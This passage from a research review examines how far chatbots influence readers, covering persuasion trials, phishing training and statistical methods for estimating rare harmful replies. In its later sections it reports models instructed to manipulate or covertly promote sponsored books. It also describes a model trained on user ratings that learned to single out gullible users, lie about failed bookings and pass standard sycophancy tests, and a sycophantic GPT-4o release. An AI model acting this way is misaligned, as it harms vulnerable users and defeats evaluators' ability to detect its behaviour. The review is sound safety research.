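The result is also statistically fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the effect could be very large or almost zero, and it was not significant in any single scenario. The persuasion came shortly after the tutorial, so the trial did not test whether any protection would remain a month later.

Ideally, training would make people refuse the swindler and still give to the charity. Trained participants complied less often in all three scenarios, but compliance fell about as much for the charity (7 percentage points) as for the swindler (6 points). The training seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since AI persuasion can also be beneficial, such as when it encourages people to exercise.

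The amounts paid are more consistent with discernment. Among people who paid anything, the trained group gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the swindler ($43, against $61). Including those who paid nothing, the trained group averaged about $50 to the charity, against $47, and about $11 to the swindler, against $20. This would be a fairly good result if it held up, but only 11 people in each group paid the swindler, so chance could easily explain the difference.

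It is unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. Trained participants rated their understanding of AI more highly, but people with higher ratings were no less likely to go along with the chatbot. Trained participants were also no more confident than the control group that they could notice or prevent AI's influence on them. In the hotel scenario, they rated the chatbot as more persuasive and more truthful than the control group did, even though fewer of them followed its recommendation. Fan and colleagues think the tutorial may have changed people's responses in ways the questionnaires did not measure. It may also just have made people more wary for the next quarter of an hour.

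In earlier experiments that Fan and colleagues cite, short warnings that AI had written a message, or that the message might be biased, did not reliably make it less persuasive.

### Trained readers at work

Workplace training against phishing, fraudulent email that tries to get people to click a link or give up a password, is the closest thing to a field test on a large population. Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

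*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight months of phishing tests in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups of nearly 4,000 and sent each employee about one fake email a month from a set of ten. In four groups, employees who clicked saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or about the email that had fooled them. In the fifth, the control group, they saw only an error message.

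Averaged over the ten emails, about 14% of the control group clicked, and the rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Staff also had to take a general security course every year, but it made no detectable difference. People who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as people overdue to repeat it.

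About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the end 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth. These figures help answer the earlier question of whether susceptibility is a fixed trait or varies from day to day. If everyone had been equally likely to click on any given email, the click rates for the ten emails imply that about 65% would have clicked at least once. If a small gullible minority had done all the clicking, the figure would have been far below 56%. Most of the risk at this organisation therefore came from ordinary employees who happened to get an email that could fool them at that moment.

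The effect was probably small partly because people hardly looked at the training. Only those who clicked saw it, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed fewer than a quarter. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who had seen one without completing it. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because completing the page of advice brought no such benefit. Each additional completed session of that page was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, perhaps because only people who click often get the chance to complete several.

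Other large studies are no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 corporate employees, in which trained staff clicked more often than untrained staff. In a smaller follow-up, Lain's team found that training had a modest benefit, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests worked just as well. Rozema and Davis also concluded that training does not work after a large study (*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, 2025), which they conducted at an international financial technology firm based in the United States (*Does Phishing Training Work?*, poster, 2025).

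Laboratory studies of phishing training have had much better results, probably because volunteers pay attention to the material. In one study, participants spent 15 minutes on the training, about as long as LLMimic takes. LLMimic's effect might therefore shrink a lot if a chatbot company offered the tutorial to users who just wanted an answer to their question. The benefits of security training also fade. In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's gains on security tests had disappeared after one to five months.

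Training may be least effective for the people who need it most. Gordon and colleagues studied employees who had to take an intensive course after failing at least five phishing tests in two years. After the course, these employees still failed more often than their coworkers, although they may have improved.

Training may work even less well against harmful influence from a chatbot. A phishing email arrives uninvited from a stranger, but a chatbot's reader asked the question and may have had months of useful answers. The trained employees also found out about their mistake within seconds, while someone misled by a chatbot may never find out and so has little chance to learn from it.

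But clicking a link takes only a moment's inattention. Giving up a medicine or handing over savings usually takes longer, which gives a trained reader time to reconsider. The fake emails were also deliberate attacks, and most chatbot replies are not, so the 14% click rate can't tell us how often a chatbot conversation would successfully influence someone. At most, the ratio between the rates for trained and untrained people might also hold for chatbots.

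Hospital staff are even less comparable to a gatekeeper. They read email between other duties and didn't know when a test was coming. A gatekeeper might gain considerably more from training, because they have one task, know when it is happening and can prepare for it.

### When an expert is persuaded

Expertise can also fail to protect a reader. Blake Lemoine was a software engineer at Google whose work included testing LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, for discriminatory and hateful language. After long conversations with it, he came to believe it was sentient, and he said so in the *Washington Post* in June 2022. Google rejected his evidence, put him on leave and dismissed him the following month.

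Lemoine knew far more about such systems than an ordinary reader, and finding their faults was part of his job. But looking for hateful language is poor preparation for a conversation that changes your own beliefs. Although Lemoine lost his job as a result, his case is a less clear example of harmful influence than a reader losing money to a false claim, because people disagree about what would make a machine sentient.

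Google said at the time that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. That count leaves out anyone who came to the same belief and kept quiet, and anyone the chatbot influenced in a less newsworthy way, so it doesn't give a reliable rate of one in several hundred. There is also no comparable group of non-experts who talked to LaMDA for as long. The case therefore shows that experts are not immune, but not whether they are safer than other people. Even experts who notice a fault may not prevent the harm. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers felt that a new model was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

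### How much protection training buys

Dividing the untrained group's rate by the trained group's gives a rough protection factor, which is about 1.2 for LLMimic and 1.1 for the phishing training at UC San Diego Health. The highest factor for any single fake email was about 3, for a message about a compromised login account that 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of the trained groups clicked on. A dedicated gatekeeper with months of preparation might do better, but nobody has measured this.

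These factors are tiny compared with the difference in scale. In the illustrative example, the chatbot has 36.5 million times as many conversations a year as the gatekeeper. If every reader took a course with a protection factor of 1.2, and the effect lasted all year, the number of successful influences would fall from 365,000 to about 304,000. Preventing about 61,000 would be well worthwhile, but another rise in users like ChatGPT's during 2026 would more than cancel the gain.

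The course would also take 15 minutes from each of 1.2 billion people. That comes to 300 million hours, or about 4,900 hours for every successful influence the course prevented. A change to the model that lowered the rate by the same amount would take none of readers' time.

Training makes more sense for the few people who could cause threshold harm. If training cuts risk by a factor of 1.2 and only the gatekeeper has had it, about 830 conversations a year with chatbot readers who have similar access match the gatekeeper's risk, instead of 1,000. With a factor of 3, about 330 are enough. Training those readers too would cost very little because there are so few of them, and at a factor of 1.2 it would cut a small risk of disaster by about a sixth.

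Requiring a second person's agreement could protect far more than training does. If each of two people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving way and they judge independently, the protection factor is 100,000. The factor would be far lower for two people who tend to fall for the same arguments, but it could still beat any training that researchers have tested.

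## Experiments on how far ordinary readers are moved

Training matters less if most readers are hard to influence. By early 2026, researchers had tested how easily people are influenced in randomised experiments on more than 120,000 people. They usually instructed the model to persuade, so the results show how far a chatbot can move people when somebody wants it to. An ordinary chat may have much less effect.

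### Policies, investments and supplements

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a steady and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two health supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again.

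The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group talked to a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third read cards that also favoured one side. The experiment therefore compares conversation with one-sided reading, and the effect would probably look larger compared with no persuasion.

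A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards favoured. The table shows how often this happened among people who began on the other side, with odds ratios relative to the cards in brackets:

| Topic | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
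| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

All of these differences from the cards are statistically significant except the 0.79 for health. But even a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip.

Participants' behaviour changed less than their beliefs. They could stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy, and 62% did so after talking to the manipulative model and 60% after talking to the other model, compared with 52% after reading the cards (odds ratios of 1.52 and 1.38 relative to the cards). About 15% gave part of their bonus to a campaign group after talking to either model, compared with 12% after reading the cards (an odds ratio of 1.25), a difference that could be due to chance. Spending on supplements hardly changed (odds ratios of 1.16 and 1.02).

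The researchers also asked for commitments that involved no money. More people agreed to sign a petition after talking to a model (odds ratios of 1.34 and 1.25). In finance and health, the researchers instead asked people to see a professional adviser, and neither model had a clear effect on whether they agreed. Agreeing to see an adviser is an odd measure of harmful influence, because a good adviser might talk the person out of a bad decision.

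The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the model had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it did not, yet it flipped participants' beliefs about equally often in both conditions. Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear more often because a participant was resisting. The automated judge that counted the cues also matched human labels only 57% of the time in borderline cases. Still, a provider could not assume that filtering out such cues had made its model much less persuasive.

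None of these percentages measures how often the model led people to harmful beliefs or acts. The researchers invented the funds and supplements and chose at random which option the model would promote. Persuading someone to pick the steadier fund counted as much as persuading them to pick the riskier one. Testing for real harm would have been unethical because the researchers would have had to cause it deliberately.

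### Political opinions and conspiracy theories

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its academic partners. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On a 100-point scale of agreement, talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points on average, and a 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

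Across all set-ups, the average effect was 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. But the more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. In the most persuasive set-ups, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

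Newer models appear to be more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found in two experiments on 10,417 people that Anthropic's Claude models of the time were about as persuasive as campaign videos. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two more experiments, with newer models and 19,145 people. Four of those models raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement.

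Political opinions are usually matters of judgment, so changing one is not necessarily harmful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to harmful influence in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49 to 99.

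The standard version of GPT-4o did almost as well, raising belief by 11.9 points, so its usual safeguards made little difference. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, the model raised belief by only 4.8 points but still lowered it by 11.2.

Costello and colleagues told the participants they had been misled and corrected the false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell to slightly below its starting level. This suggests that immediate correction can undo such beliefs, but a person misled at home usually gets none. The study could not measure how long the belief would have lasted without correction.

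Models that had no instructions to persuade had much less effect in the one experiment that tested them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy with a model. The model moved people over 10 percentage points more when it was told to argue for one side than when it wasn't. The researchers detected no effect from the model without those instructions, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful. This is reassuring about ordinary political conversations, but it is weak evidence about people who ask a chatbot about their own illness or marriage.

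### Sponsored books

Companies have an obvious reason to instruct a chatbot to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading chatbots. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
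|---|---|---|
| Placed first in search results | 22.4% | |
| Placed first by a chatbot | 26.8% | |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The chatbots persuaded people largely by underselling the other books. They described those books flatly or with caveats, which predicted success better than praise for the sponsored book did. A reader on guard against a hard sell could easily miss this.

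The warning and labels did little good. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant, and even if it were real, the protection factor would be about 1.1, the same as for the phishing training. The comparison is also less reliable because Salvi and colleagues recruited the warned group a few weeks after the unwarned one.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. Most who had wanted their book still wanted it, so the harm was slight. Being persuaded to take out an unnecessary loan or use an unsuitable medicine would be more harmful.

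### Many people moved slightly, or a few moved greatly

An average effect doesn't show how the effect is distributed. Suppose a conversation moves opinions by 10 points on average, close to the figure in the British study. Any of these patterns would produce that average:

| Share of readers who move | How far each of them moves | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 points | 10 |
| 1 in 5 | 50 points | 10 |
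| 1 in 10 | 100 points | 10 |

The last row is the limit, because nobody can move more than 100 points on a 100-point scale. An average shift of 10 points therefore can't come entirely from a gullible 1%.

In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points compared with only listing those books first, so it must have changed the choice of at least 34 in every 100 people. By the same reasoning, the manipulative model in the finance test changed the outcome for at least 30 in every 100 people who had started on the other side. Many people are susceptible to mild influence over low-stakes decisions.

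Researchers can learn more by comparing the spread of the changes. People's answers vary when they rate the same statement twice, even without any attempt to persuade them. If those changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, adding 10 points to everyone's second answer leaves the standard deviation at 15. If one person in five moves by 50 points instead, it rises to 25. Researchers could easily tell these two cases apart in a trial with thousands of participants.

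In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 8% of participants moved at least 40 points towards a conspiracy theory when the model argued for it. This 8% contributed at least 3.2 points of the 13.7-point average shift, or about 23%. They contributed at most 6 points, or 44%, because all participants started above 25 and so could not rise by more than 75. The effect was uneven, but most of it came from people who moved less than 40 points.

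These figures are rough. The study had no group that only rated the theory twice, so some of the large changes may be noise. Anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, so the figures could miss some very susceptible people.

Tests have found few traits that predict how easily a person is persuaded. Aldahoul and colleagues found no difference by news consumption, interest in politics or familiarity with chatbots, but people moved less when the model argued against their own party. In the conspiracy experiments, trust in AI made no consistent difference, but people already inclined to believe in conspiracies were harder to talk out of one. In the DeepMind policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit money, though their existing views strengthened less often.

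Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model information about the reader added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, which they take as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. The result is reasonable evidence that different people don't need very different arguments, but weaker evidence that people are equally susceptible. If a tenth of readers believed almost anything and the rest believed nothing, tailoring the message would make no difference either.

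Pooling the results of separate studies cannot settle the question yet. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders (standardised difference 0.02, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied a lot between studies. The paper tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained this variation, but did not compare kinds of reader. None of the three factors was significant alone. Together they seemed to explain 82% of the variation, but with only 12 results to fit, that may be chance. The cut-off for including studies was May 2025, before the newer models that outdid campaign advertisements.

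Even if everyone moves by the same small amount, the resulting harm can fall on very few people. Suppose people's inclination to do something dangerous follows a bell curve, and only the most inclined 1 in 100,000 do it. If a chatbot shifts everyone's inclination upward by 0.3 standard deviations, about 3.7 in 100,000 will do it. Real inclinations may not follow a bell curve that far from the average, so the exact number means little, but a small general shift can still multiply a rare outcome.

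### Why these trials cannot detect a rate of 1 in 100,000

If 1 reader in 100,000 moved across the whole scale after a single conversation, the average would rise by a thousandth of a point. In the British study, the margin of error on the effect of personalisation alone was about 200 times as large.

Counting severe cases directly would not help much. If all 10,101 people in the DeepMind tests had talked to a model that seriously harmed 1 in 100,000 users, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no case. With 76,977 people, the chance would still be 46%.

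When a trial finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 76,977 conversations, that is about 1 in 26,000, which would mean about 3,900 cases a day across 100 million daily conversations. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers would need 300,000 conversations without a case.

That calculation assumes that the harm never happens without a chatbot. If instead 1 person in 1,000 stops taking a needed medicine in a given month anyway, and chatbots add 1 in 100,000, a trial would need about 157 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. These persuasion trials also didn't track people's medicines, savings or families, so they provide no evidence that the rate of severe harm is zero, or that it is as high as 1 in 100,000.

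### The case that people are not gullible

Sceptics doubt that chatbots will mislead people on a large scale. Costello and colleagues, citing the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, summarise the view that people are not gullible. On this view, people can tell strong arguments from weak ones and respond more to the strong ones, which may help explain why mass persuasion is so difficult.

Several of the experimental results fit this view. Facts persuaded the British participants more than psychological techniques did. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, large changes of belief were twice as common when the model argued against the theory as when it argued for it (16% of participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 8%). Part of that gap may be because belief started at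 about 55, slightly above the midpoint, and so had more room to fall than to rise.

But responding to good arguments protects people only if they can tell which arguments are good. Participants in the conspiracy experiments rated the case for the theory as stronger than the case against it, and they trusted AI more afterward. A model can also mislead with true statements by leaving out their context. Checking each claim separately would have turned up little wrong in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, yet in those conversations the model without safeguards still raised belief by 13.4 points, almost exactly its overall average.

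### The price of a changed vote

The other sceptical argument concerns reach. People can't be persuaded by a conversation they never have, and most don't want to discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to put a price on this. They took the lasting effect of a persuasive conversation to be 5 percentage points, so 20 conversations would change one person's mind. They then measured how much it cost to get someone to talk:

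| Way of finding people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| A paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

The researchers estimated that conventional video advertisements cost $100 per vote gained. The chatbot looks cheaper, but it is hard to use on a large scale. The survey panel has about 110,000 active American members, enough to gain 5,500 votes. When the researchers advertised on social media that they would pay people to use the chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

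The cost comparison depends heavily on how much weaker the advertisements are assumed to be at home than in the survey. Chen and colleagues reduced the advertisements' effect to 1% of what they had measured in the survey, because people at home pay less attention. That was the lowest figure any of their 12 experts gave. The median was 14%, which would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 per voter. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With the same 14%, the chatbot would cost between $340 and $530 per voter, though people who choose to start a conversation probably pay more attention than people waiting for a video to end. On these figures, a campaign has little reason to give up advertising, even if newer models are 50% more persuasive.

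A company that already runs a popular chatbot would pay only for computing, because its users come to it. Chen and colleagues put that cost at about 5 cents per conversation, which works out to $1 per persuaded voter. If the company had its model argue for one side with 100 million users, the same 5-point effect would persuade 5 million of them. The limit on reach protects the public much better from outsiders than from the provider or anyone who gains control of the provider's instructions. It offers no protection against accidental harm, because the person who is misled started the conversation.

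### The readers missing from the trials

The participants in these studies were mostly paid members of survey panels who had passed several filters. In the book study, the researchers turned away 65% of the people who answered the first questionnaire for not reading enough e-books. The rest had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Costello and colleagues excluded both firm believers and firm sceptics, which made the experiment cleaner but left out people already close to acting on a conspiracy theory.

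These filters may bias the results in both directions. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that panel members engaged more readily with the chatbot than people recruited through advertisements. The trials could therefore overstate the effect on an average person while missing the few who are most at risk. Someone in a manic episode is unlikely to take paid surveys and would probably fail the attention checks. Akbulut and colleagues list vulnerable people, mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects that still need testing.

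The conversations were also short. The British ones averaged nine minutes and were capped at ten exchanges, whereas a heavy user may talk to the same chatbot every day for months. Over that time, the user could come to trust the chatbot more, or could tire of its habits and discount what it says. Salvi and colleagues consider both possible, and a single session can't show which is more common. An average over short sessions also would not reveal a model that behaved well with most people and manipulated only those it had identified as susceptible.

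Most of the trials also had a model push people in a direction the researchers had chosen, whereas a sycophantic chatbot follows the reader's lead. Another measure from the DeepMind study comes closest to testing this, because it covers people who were neutral or already leaned the way the model argued. In the finance task, 17% of them moved at least halfway from their starting view to the extreme after reading the cards, compared with 42% after talking to the model that had instructions not to deceive. The same model made no significant difference to how often people put money into supplements, and in the health task it strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did. Agreement from a chatbot can therefore harden a view considerably in one setting and have no such effect in another, even among healthy volunteers with little at stake.

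## Tests of the model without human readers

Researchers could not deliberately harm anyone in the persuasion trials, and the trials probably missed the people most at risk. Testing the model without human readers avoids both problems. Software can send it millions of messages, and a researcher can play someone who is losing touch with reality, without putting any reader in danger. These tests measure how often a model produces harmful replies, but not what a reader would do after seeing them.

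### What a clean test leaves open

If a model gives no harmful replies in n test conversations, its true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as about 3/n, just as in a persuasion trial that finds no cases. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate would pass the test only about 5% of the time (e^(−3) is about 0.05).

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. After 300 uneventful operations, a surgeon still can't exclude a rate of 1 disaster in 100. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the rule gives these limits:

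| Clean test conversations | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful replies a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 3,000 |
| 1.5 million | 1 in 500,000 | 200 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Most safety tests belong near the top of the table. They typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

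The last column gives upper limits, and the true numbers could be zero. A review of drug-safety methods, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warns that the rule can make a side effect seem more common than it is. It adds that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 1% of the 1.5 million test conversations involve vulnerable users, testers have only 15,000 clean conversations with such people, so the rate for them could be as high as 1 in 5,000.

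All of this assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. A million harmless answers to recipe questions would provide almost no evidence of how a model talks to someone in a manic episode.

### One question, ten thousand replies

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a test misses if it records only one reply per prompt. The researchers gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safeguards, and compared each model's single most predictable reply with 10,000 randomly varied ones.

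| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which replies were harmful, and even a very good judge makes mistakes over 10,000 attempts per request. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false hit. Olmo's result suggests that the judge did better, since an error rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced more hits than were recorded. Some models' replies may be harder to classify than others, but false hits probably can't explain the figures for the two Llama models.

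Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals so that it produces harmful replies much more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a hundredth of a harmful reply. More generally, a harmful reply x has the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the altered one. Harmless replies count as zero, and the average over all replies is the estimated probability of a harmful reply. The estimates matched those from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But the method requires access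 to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one hateful request, the most dangerous rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A billion users will together try far more wordings than a tester, who usually tries one or a few.

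### Forecasting the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures before they happen. They start by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour may still have a 1 in a million chance of doing so, so measuring this probability gives more information than recording a pass.

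They then look only at the prompts with the highest chances, because a few prompts often account for most of the risk. The highest chance rises as a model receives more prompts. Among n prompts, it is roughly the level that only 1 prompt in n exceeds.

Jones and colleagues extend this beyond the test using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions, and the researchers assume the Gumbel distribution. They convert each chance p into a score, −ln(−ln p). If the assumption holds, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

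On that line, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst chance by the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter each time:

| Number of prompts | Chance for the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−8 (1 in 100 million) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−6 (1 in a million) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−4.5 (1 in 32,000) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−3.4 (1 in 2,400) | Forecast |

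The same line gives the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour, using the earlier formula with a different p for each prompt. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to produce the behaviour.

The main test concerned requests for help with dangerous substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, including forecasts from as few as 100 prompts, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A low forecast is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

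Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors would have made little practical difference, because the test measured the chance of one exact sentence, which was often tiny. In a smaller test on one model, Jones and colleagues instead counted any reply that contained the key information, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

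Nobody has checked the method at the scale of a public chatbot. The paper's largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. A day with 100 million conversations would require a forecast covering more than 100,000 times as many as a 900-prompt test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but they could not verify this. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so the forecasts don't account for users who change their approach or bring a new kind of problem.

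*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains AI agents so that their behaviour on a small set of tasks better predicts their worst behaviour on a large set. That would help a developer decide whether to release a model, although failures can still be serious when they are predictable.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a more direct way of making tests resemble real use. Its researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off at some point and have the new model write the next reply. They then count the unwanted replies. *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports a total of about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of unwanted behaviour.

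The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains that the researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before they could see any data from actual use. They therefore could not adjust the forecast afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the estimates were informative and did better than estimates based on deliberately difficult conversations.

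Even this test is small compared with daily use. A behaviour that never appeared in 1.3 million conversations could still occur up to about 230 times a day, by the rule of three. The sample also includes only people who let OpenAI use their data. OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers can rarely repeat the test, because companies usually can't share private conversations.

Each simulated conversation also stops after one new reply, and no reader sees it. All of these methods predict what a model writes, but successful influence also depends on the reader. If 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, the rate of successful influence is 1 in 100,000 when 1 reader in 10 acts on such a reply, and 1 in 10 million when only 1 reader in 1,000 does. With dangerous technical information, the share of readers who can act on it at all depends on access.

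Counting harmful replies can also miss some influence altogether, such as the conspiracy beliefs that GPT-4o strengthened with mostly accurate claims.

### A model that learned to pick its targets

The calculation above treats the reply and the reader's reaction as separate, which is wrong if a model responds differently to susceptible people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how ordinary training could produce such a model.

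Companies would like to train chatbots on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams and colleagues simulated this with Llama-3-8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In one setting, the simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Some gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to give in, and the rest preferred sound advice.

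When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model still learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The background text for the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target them even when the text gave other cues instead.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In another, where the chatbot had been lying about failed travel bookings, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking.

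This experiment is now historical, and it used a small model and simulated users who were cruder than real people. But the danger of training on approval turned out to be real. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. Sharma and colleagues have since found that real users tend to approve of conversations that could undermine their judgment. However, that version of GPT-4o flattered people in general, so its failure is not evidence that a public chatbot has learned to single out susceptible users.

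Targeting would be a particular problem for anyone who relies on a gatekeeper. The model in this experiment behaved well with people like a forewarned, sceptical examiner. Such an examiner could talk to it for weeks, find nothing wrong and approve its release to people it would treat quite differently.

### Conversations with a simulated delusional user

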